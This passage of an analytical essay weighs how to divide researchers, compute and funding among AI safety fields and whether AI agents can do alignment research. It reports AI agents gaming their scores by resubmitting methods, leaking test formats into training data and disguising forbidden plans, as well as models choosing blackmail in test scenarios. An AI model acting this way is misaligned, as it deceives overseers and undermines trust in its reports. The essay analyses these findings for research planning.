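Attention to AGI could also speed up the race to build it. Investors and governments that hear warnings about how powerful AGI would be may conclude that it is worth having first. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic were worried about the dangers of AGI, and their companies are now among the leaders in building it. But this risk was a stronger reason for silence when few people had heard of AGI. Now that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars, another academic paper on the dangers is unlikely to alert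 any major investor or government to AGI's potential.

Academics could also speed up the race by training students who then take capability jobs. Suppose 100 people finish doctorates in AI safety, and 20 of them go to work on capabilities. Those 20 would add 0.02% to a capabilities field of 100,000 people, while the other 80 would add about 7% to a safety field of 1,100. This seems worthwhile unless the 20 are exceptionally able.

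### When safety research makes AI more capable

Some safety research directly improves capabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. Someone comparing two answers to a programming question will usually prefer the one that works. Training on thousands of such choices makes the model more competent, as well as more polite and better at following instructions.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined the overlap by checking whether generally more capable models also score better on safety tests. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ability tests into one capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. Then they measured the correlation between the models' ranking on that score and their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are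 unrelated, and a negative number means that more capable models tend to score worse on that safety test.

| Test | Safe behaviour | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
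| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so the first four safety tests mostly measured ability. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. A company could train a larger model, get higher scores and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They advise researchers to work on problems that will persist or get worse with larger models, rather than those that larger models will solve anyway.

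This is sensible advice, but the correlations show only that more capable models get higher safety scores, not that safety research increases capability. A test that is misleading for comparing different models can also be useful for studying changes to a single model. For instance, the Brier score, which measures how good a model's probabilities are, mostly tracks accuracy when one compares different models, but it can still show whether a new method makes a given model's confidence more realistic. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to forget such limits on a test's use once it becomes popular.

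They also call alignment theory, which derives current research problems from imagined future dangers, a "counterproductive paradigm" for machine learning. Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. It shows that people are poor at guessing which benchmarks track capability, but the study left out areas without established benchmarks, which may include theoretical fields such as agent foundations.

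The models in that study are now old, but later work also finds that the overlap depends heavily on the measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The score's correlation with a test of general knowledge was 0.71 when it gave equal credit for recognising safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when it counted just the safe ones. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

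Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge were better at customer-service tasks but more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios. The correlation between knowledge and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes similar preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks, in which more capable models misbehaved more or were easier to attack. These results are tentative, since an apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks in Wang's study, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18 models. But if greater capability makes some behaviour worse, companies won't fix it just by building more capable models, so research on it is a good use of extra effort.

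### A rule for dividing researchers

Suppose a fixed number of researchers, R, has to be divided among several fields, and each field has logarithmic returns. The aim is to maximise the sum of

Sᵢ·kᵢ·ln(Rᵢ)

over all the fields, where Sᵢ is what is at stake in field i, kᵢ is its tractability and Rᵢ is the number of people in it. At the best division, the next person adds the same amount, Sᵢ·kᵢ/Rᵢ, in every field, because otherwise moving someone would increase the total. Since the fields must add up to R,

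Rᵢ/R = Sᵢ·kᵢ ÷ (sum of S·k over all fields)

Each field's share of the researchers equals its share of the total S·k. Hanson's rule of allocating effort in proportion to probability and stakes is the special case in which all fields are equally tractable.

For example, suppose 800 people work in three fields and 800 more are about to join. The current numbers below roughly follow the 2025 count, except for agent foundations, where the number is a guess. Researchers in all three fields are trying to prevent the same catastrophe, so each field has S = 10. The values of k are invented.

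| Field | People now | S·k | Best total | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of existing models | 550 | 10 × 6 = 60 | 960 | 410 |
| Strategy | 200 | 10 × 3 = 30 | 480 | 280 |
| Agent foundations | 50 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 160 | 110 |

Safety research on existing models should have 60% of all researchers, but only 51% of newcomers should join it because it already has more than 60% of current researchers. If there were fewer newcomers, the percentage joining it should be even lower. If only 100 people were joining, all of them should go into strategy and agent foundations, because the next person adds about 1.4 times as much in strategy, and 1.8 times as much in agent foundations, as in safety research on existing models.

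The result depends heavily on k. Strategy should get no newcomers if it is three times less tractable than in the example, and nearly all of them if it is three times more tractable.

| k for strategy | Newcomers to safety of existing models | Newcomers to strategy | Newcomers to agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 650 | 0 | 150 |
| 3 | 410 | 280 | 110 |
| 9 | 50 | 700 | 50 |

Nobody knows the tractability of strategy research to within a factor of three, so a funder can't use the rule to decide how many posts to pay for. But mistakes do less harm than the table suggests. If a funder assumes k = 3, the newcomers still achieve 84% of what the best division would have achieved when k is really 9, and 89% when it is really 1. If all 800 instead work on the safety of existing models, they achieve 89% of the best possible when k is 1, but only 37% when k is 9. Spreading people across fields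 is therefore much safer than putting them all in the largest one.

The rule also depends on the form of the returns. With square-root returns, the best number of people in a field is proportional to (S·k)², so the most promising field gets far more people. The best totals in the example would be about 1,252, 313 and 35, and agent foundations would already have too many people.

The fields may also depend on each other. A method for controlling AI and a law requiring companies to use it might each be useless without the other. In the extreme case, the value of two fields is the product of their progress, k₁·ln(R₁) × k₂·ln(R₂), rather than the sum. Changing either k then changes the total value, but the best division is always half the people in each field. The real value is probably somewhere between the sum and the product, which is another reason not to let one field grow while the other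 stays tiny.

### Where computing power for safety should come from

Companies have to divide computing power as well as people. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a company that uses its chips for capability research, safety research and serving customers. To do more safety research, the company has to take computing power from one of the other two.

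In the main example, the company starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. With this split, it takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best experts. The chance of losing control of the AI along the way is 75%, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present as an estimate. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces the danger from then on.

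Taking computing power from customers gives them a worse service but doesn't delay the technology. Taking it from capability research slows the technology, which has three effects:

- Safety researchers have more time to learn before each new capability arrives.
- The company spends longer with each dangerous system.
- Customers wait longer for better models, and for any chips that capability research will no longer need once it has finished.

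At the point where Gan compares the two options, taking a percentage point from capability research reduces the danger 25% more than taking it from customers. It delays the finish by 0.11 months, about three days.

Whether customers lose less when the computing power comes from them or from capability research depends on what happens to the chips after the work is finished. If customers can use all the chips that capability research releases, their share rises to 95%, so they lose a lot with each day of delay. They then lose 68% more if the computing power comes from capability research than if it comes directly from them. That loss is too large for a 25% greater reduction in danger, so customers should give up the computing power. If customers can't use the released chips, they lose 6% less when the computing power comes from capability research, and the danger also falls more, so capability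 research should give it up. The dividing line is a customer share of 63.5% after the work is finished.

If capability research starts with more than 64% of computing power, Gan finds that extra computing for safety should come from capability research even if customers could use every released chip. One reason is that research speed in the model depends on the square root of computing power. Losing one percentage point out of 50 slows research by about 1%, but losing one out of 64 slows it by only about 0.8%, so the delay is shorter. Customers also start with less (31% rather than 45%), so each point taken from them hurts more.

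Real companies are close to this 64% threshold. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at most 38% of its computing spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. That leaves at least 62% and 73%, respectively, for everything else. The 73% is above the threshold, which suggests taking computing power from capability research. But it includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64%. OpenAI spent about three quarters of its computing budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, so the recommendation could change from one year to the next.

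The recommendation also depends on how one values the services customers lose. If extra computing power quickly becomes less useful to customers as they get more of it, those with little left should keep it. If its value falls more slowly than Gan assumes, they should give up that computing power even when they couldn't use the released chips. Other assumptions matter just as much. The model has one company, represents its rivals only by a deadline, and in the main version assumes the danger ends when the work is finished.

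Safety research reduces risk more when most of it is done early, because early knowledge protects against all the later danger. If customers give up a fixed share of services throughout, the risk falls from 75% to 58%. If they give up a similar value of services but mostly at the start, it falls to 51%. When the initial risk is 25%, giving up services mostly at the start lowers it to 14%.

Gan also asks what a regulator would most want to know before setting the shares. Knowing whether safety research speeds up capabilities removes the largest possible regret, 5.9 percentage points of risk, while knowing whether safety research is unusually weak doesn't reduce it. This result comes from a small set of artificial cases, but it suggests that academics could usefully measure how much different kinds of safety research contribute to capabilities. The benchmark correlations in *Safetywashing*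 don't show this.

### What strategy research could contribute

The compute model is an example of strategy research. One economist produced it without needing a laboratory, using Anthropic's Claude to help with the algebra, code and editing. It answers a question that matters to companies and governments but technical safety research can't settle, because the answer depends on what customers lose as well as on what makes AI safe.

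Economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal proposed a wider research agenda for the economics of transformative AI in 2025. It covers nine challenges: economic growth, innovation, the distribution of income, decision-making power, economic relations between countries, the flow of information, safety risks, human well-being, and the transition to a transformed economy.

These subjects need a different kind of research from most current studies of AI and jobs. An economist can measure how a chatbot affects a call centre by comparing workers who have it with workers who don't. No such comparison exists for an economy in which machines do most intellectual work, so economists would have to ask which of their theories would still hold. For example, governments that raise most of their money by taxing wages would need another source if wages fell, and people who can no longer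 earn a living would need some other claim on what the machines produce. Such questions are worth studying even if AGI turns out to be perfectly safe.

The agenda also shows why strategy shouldn't count as one small field. An expert on tax can't easily take over the work of an expert on arms control. Spreading 200 people evenly over the nine challenges would put about 22 on each and leave nobody for law, philosophy or forecasting. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* raises further questions, such as which areas most need defensive technology and how governments could speed it up. A few good researchers could make a visible difference to many of these subjects.

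The main reason to doubt that strategy research should get the extra effort is that it is hard to check. An engineer can test whether a method stops a model from lying, but nobody can rerun the world economy to compare tax policies for AGI. Economists may also drift towards studying current uses of AI, such as in call centres, where the data are better and journal reviewers know how to judge the results. That is a reason to fund people to work on particular questions about AGI, rather than to fund more economics research on AI in general.

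## Should the work be done in universities, companies or governments?

Economists aren't the only academics with reasons to avoid questions about AGI, and many of those reasons come from what universities reward.

### What universities reward

Academics advance mainly by publishing. Trueblood and colleagues (2025) note in *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform* that academic credit often depends on prestigious publications, citations and journals' impact factors. These don't measure how important a subject is.

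Hanson gives a harsher theory in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser (2013), *Robin Hanson on Serious Futurism*. He thinks universities mainly identify impressive people. Researchers impress their colleagues by using difficult, standard methods that other experts can judge, and a topic chosen for its importance may give them little chance to do so. The future is an especially bad topic for this. A historian can show a command of documents and artefacts, and a statistician can often confirm a result with next week's data, but someone who forecasts the effects of AGI may retire before anyone knows whether the forecast was right.

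Academics who study subjects that fascinate the public also risk looking like enthusiasts. Hanson gives the example of the search for aliens, which researchers made respectable by scanning the sky with radio telescopes. This took equipment and skills that enthusiasts didn't have, but the researchers set aside most other questions about aliens.

Something similar may have happened to AI safety. Interpretability and red-teaming use methods that machine learning researchers already respect, and both have grown quickly, while few papers on strategy reach the same conferences. Agent foundations fits the theory less well, because it has stayed tiny even though it uses hard mathematics, which ought to impress people.

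The boundaries between disciplines may explain that better. In his post *Academia’s Abstraction Failure*, Hanson compares academic subfields to cities and most other possible topics to empty countryside. Someone who finds an important topic outside the existing subfields may have no journal to publish it in, no programme to fund it and no department that hires specialists in it. Many questions about AGI have this problem. A study of how to share the income from automated companies might need an economist, a lawyer and a computer scientist, and the colleagues who decide on each one's promotion would understand only the part in their own field.

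Hanson also claims that only about 2% of academics could explain coherently why their research is nearly the most cost-effective available. A commenter pointed out that the figure came from a Twitter poll open to anyone, so it means little. The commenter also asked why explaining this should be the researcher's responsibility rather than the funder's. That is a fair question, since funders can change what academics work on by paying for it. When the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, offered grants for alignment research, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, as it reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

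Money doesn't remove every bad incentive in academia. In *Best cause* (2019), Hanson argues that academics get credit for proving theorems about a new institution and testing it in simple experiments, but not for adapting it to messy real conditions. For example, an economist might get credit for publishing a model of a treaty limiting AI chips, but little for working out with officials how inspectors would count the chips.

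Peer review also favours quick work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites two experiments in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Suppose a routine paper has a 25% chance of acceptance and an ambitious one, which takes four times as long, has a 50% chance. Four routine papers then give a 68% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.75⁴), so a young researcher who needs a publication has a better chance with the routine papers.

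### What each setting does well

Companies have the most advanced models and the people who built them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents can do alignment research. They ran most of their experiments on small public models, but they also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours of trials, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Researchers outside Anthropic would have needed the company's permission to run this experiment.

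Outsiders can't easily repeat the study either, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. It sells the models that did the research, and it benefits if people believe that AI can do much of the work of making AI safe. The paper describes its weaknesses fairly openly, including cheating by the agents, and its code is public. But a company can still choose which studies to run and which to publish.

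Universities are freer to report results that companies wouldn't like. Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton, gave a leading AI agent two open-ended research questions and found that it couldn't answer either to a publishable standard. They used a model that Anthropic sells to the public, with $3,000 of credits for each question. Independent researchers can still have opinions, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the project's leaders, had argued in 2023 that extinction from AI was not an urgent priority. But he has no product that depends on what the study found, and the team published the agent's work on one of the questions so that others could judge it.

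Universities also have the economists, lawyers and philosophers that strategy research needs, and they train many of the people companies and governments later hire.

Government institutes can get access to models without selling them. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, according to its page on *The Alignment Project*. In one study, the institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones on cyber tasks. Recent open models did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this estimate to judge how long they have to prepare before anyone can download a dangerous capability. Developers of both open and closed models have a commercial interest in the result, so it helps that a public body made the estimate.

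A government can also act on what its researchers find, though a testing institute can't by itself stop a company from releasing a model. The institute's work also follows the government's priorities. Britain's institute used to be called the AI Safety Institute, and its newer grants emphasise national security. Someone who wants to study how AGI could make a government too powerful would be better off in a university.

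Few countries could copy the British institute quickly. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and its American equivalent's at $10 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government announced another £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken through security during tests.

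The answer depends on the kind of work. Experiments on unreleased models have to be done inside companies or with their cooperation. Checking what companies claim about their models is better done by people they don't employ. Most strategy research needs neither unreleased models nor a company's permission.

### Computing power and access to models

One common reason for doubting that academics can contribute is that they lack computing power. The Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute's main grant programme for alignment, offers computing for experiments "beyond typical academic reach". According to the technology news site DIGIT, this includes up to £5 million of cloud computing credits. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent £5 million on computing every three hours or slightly more, on average.

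That comparison understates what academics can do, because most of Anthropic's computing serves customers or makes models more capable. Much safety research needs very little computing. In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, each method had to train a small model in about 30 minutes on one advanced chip. They scored roughly 150 methods for each problem, or about 75 hours of training on that chip. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A university laboratory with a few good chips could do this kind of research, although testing the models and running the AI agents would cost extra.

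Open-weight models also help with access. Researchers can look inside and retrain them, which they usually can't do with a model they rent from a company. If the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones, academics can study fairly recent abilities. But that estimate is for cyber tasks, and the gap could be wider elsewhere. The largest open models also need far more hardware than the small ones Chen and colleagues used.

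The limit is harder to overcome for research that requires a model's training history. To learn when a model starts to deceive people, for example, a researcher may need copies of the model from several stages of training, as well as the training data. Companies could share these with selected academics without using much computing power, but they would have to trust the academics with commercial secrets.

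Companies and governments also compete with universities for people. The AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such moves don't necessarily reduce safety research, and someone who leaves a university may get more done with better models, but the university loses a supervisor. If a company hires a professor who would have trained ten more doctoral students, the field may lose several researchers for the one the company gains. Fellowships and joint posts do less damage. Two of the Anthropic study's three authors have university ties. One is at Berkeley, and the other is an Anthropic fellow who lists a New York University address.

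### Grants, and what limits growth

The Alignment Project began in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, and Canadian and Australian public bodies. The institute has run two smaller programmes, described in its announcement *Strengthening AI Resilience* and in Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

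| Programme | Total | Grants | Size of each grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | At most £4 million | 20 | Up to £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | £5 million | – | Up to £200,000 |

The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, which would pay for one researcher for three years if a researcher costs £150,000 a year. At that rate, the whole fund would pay for 60 people for three years. That would be a large addition to the roughly 130 technical safety staff counted at university groups in 2025, but some of the money will go on computing and some to organisations outside universities.

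The awards also span disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules, incentives and control over what an AI remembers could shape its behaviour. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are trying to make training outcomes more predictable. These established academics can work on AI safety using their own methods, so they face less of the career risk that Hanson describes.

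Philanthropists have funded such work for longer. According to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had made public grants totalling $196 million for work on potential risks from AI by December 2021. That is about five times the Alignment Project's total, though not all of the grants concerned existential risk.

Company money puts the independence of academic research at risk. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funds. Expert reviewers and a board assess the proposals, which is much better than having OpenAI choose them. A researcher who hopes for another grant might still hesitate to publish findings that would embarrass a backer.

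The applications give some idea of whether money or a lack of good proposals limits the field's growth. Of the 800 or more applicants, the AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so many academics want funding for alignment research. Funding the other 41 at the average grant would have cost about £18 million. After that, the institute would have had to turn to proposals it had already rejected on grounds such as relevance, feasibility and the ability of the team. This suggests that good proposals would run out soon after the money did, although the size of a shortlist depends partly on the fund's budget. With £100 million, the institute might have shortlisted 200.

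The help that comes with the grants suggests that experienced advisers are scarce. Staff worked with shortlisted applicants on their plans, and grantees can discuss ideas with an alignment expert. Newcomers from mathematics or economics may have excellent methods but not know which problems matter or what others have already tried. This fits with the shortage of senior researchers to supervise beginners, which money can't quickly fix.

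Unreliable funding is a further obstacle. In February 2026 the institute said it would open another round that summer. By August applications were closed, and the institute thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A professor who takes on a doctoral student has to find about five years of funding. More departments might hire in the subject if they could apply to a smaller fund that opens every year, rather than a large one that may not return. The institute could use the £120 million announced in October to provide such a fund.

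### A narrow field with few outside checks

Expanding the field would not necessarily improve it. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk has relied too much on one set of ideas, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines the beliefs that there is great value in humans becoming something more than human, that people should maximise the total well-being in the universe, and that the far future matters overwhelmingly.

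Cremer and Kemp think few people hold all three beliefs. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and only some consequentialists would want to maximise total well-being. The beliefs also shape how existential catastrophe is defined. Under Bostrom's early definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years but never developed advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp add that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, with disproportionate support from very rich people.

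Cremer and Kemp worry that a narrow group could recommend responses that do more harm than good. Someone who thinks the whole future is at stake may accept emergency powers or surveillance that most people would reject. They want researchers to separate the study of how humanity might die out from theories about why that would be bad, borrow better methods from disaster research, and let more people help judge proposed policies.

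This criticism applies more to strategy than to experimental safety research. A test of whether a model lies gives the same result whatever the tester thinks about posthuman life. The criticism also doesn't undermine arguments that count only people now alive, such as Jones's. But values affect which risks get studied and which policies researchers recommend, so a field that advises governments should include people with different values. Public deliberation could help show how much surveillance people would accept for greater safety, but not whether the surveillance would work.

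A broader range of people want to join the field than when Cremer and Kemp first wrote. Applications to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries, but the grants went to projects in only eight.

Another complaint is that researchers seldom check one another's results. Navaie argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) that alignment research needs stricter standards than most AI research because it has to show that something will not happen. A chatbot that answers 99.9% of questions well is excellent for most purposes, but the other 0.1% could include a serious failure.

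Navaie looked for five good practices in ten alignment papers. Nine papers discussed remaining risks or limitations, and four reported worst-case results or results under attack. Only one met his standard for transparency, and only one met his standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim.

With only ten papers, the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28%, and Navaie did all the coding himself. The test was also almost bound to give a low number, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of its own main result. Nobody else has had time to attempt one, though an outside audit before publication is possible. Counting how many important results other teams check within a few years would be more informative. Navaie plans a larger study with at least 30 papers and a second coder.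 Including ordinary machine learning papers would help, because the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse.

Universities are well suited to replication. A doctoral student can learn a great deal by repeating an experiment, and a professor has less reason than a company's employee to hope that the company was right. But journals and hiring committees prefer new results, so funders would probably have to pay for replication specifically.

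### Will AI do the research instead?

Adding people may be less useful if AI systems can soon do their work. Two studies from summer 2026 give conflicting evidence, although their main experiments used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten well-known faults to fix in small models, such as deception, revealing private information, and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried them out and shared the results. Their aim was to raise the model's scores on three to five safety tests without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

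(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if there was even one test on which it didn't improve the model. For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved the model on another test the agents had never seen.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and each researcher $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding chips, while a single human idea could cost $1,200.

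Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The agents could see their results and try again, while each researcher had one attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, so it probably includes some luck. An idea scored zero if it failed to bring improvement on even one test, which was especially harsh on people who couldn't revise their ideas. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero while preserving the model's abilities.

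Agents that began from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. So for problems with a clear score, experienced people may have little to add once they have chosen the tests.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, they copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Claude Opus 4.8 itself confirmed which cases counted as cheating, so the true number could be higher if it missed tricks it could also invent.

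Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on research that has no score to optimize. They gave it the main questions from two unpublished papers and six days to answer each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for a conference. The scores were 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent did all the engineering without help. It failed mostly at judgement. In both projects it gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and it declared ideas false after testing them on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers criticised the design, it added caveats instead of changing the experiment. It finished with hours left and more than half of its $3,000 unspent.

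Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had done the work and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same faults, so the faults weren't limited to one model. Stronger models have appeared since, and the team plans to test them.

The two results are compatible. Agents can do very well when someone has already decided what counts as success, but struggle when they have to decide that for themselves. Many important questions about AGI require deciding what counts as success. For example, nobody has a benchmark that tests whether a theory of AI motivation is correct or whether a treaty would survive a crisis.

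*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a dangerous failure that could happen even if no AI is malicious. Agents produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor people notice, and developers then release a system they wrongly believe is safe. The danger is greatest in work that people find hard to judge, and giving agents more of that work would create more results to check.

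The effect on the value of another researcher depends on whether AI replaces people or helps them. Suppose a field has R people, and AI systems do the work of another A people. With logarithmic returns, the field's value is S·k·ln(R + A), and the next person adds

S·k/(R + A)

If 1,000 people work alongside AI systems that do the work of 9,000, the next person adds only a tenth as much as before.

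If AI instead makes every researcher m times as productive, the value is S·k·ln(m·R). This equals S·k·ln(m) + S·k·ln(R), so the next person still adds S·k/R. The field achieves more, but the value of joining it doesn't change, however large m is. In practice, AI will do both, replacing people at running experiments and helping them with most other things. People who can check results might even become more valuable, because there will be more results to check.

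This matters most to universities, because they train people for work that is years away. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 and learns mainly to raise scores on existing safety tests could be competing with a $4-an-hour AI agent well before finishing. It would be safer to learn to design the tests, to recognise when a convincing result is wrong, or to work on a question that has no test yet.
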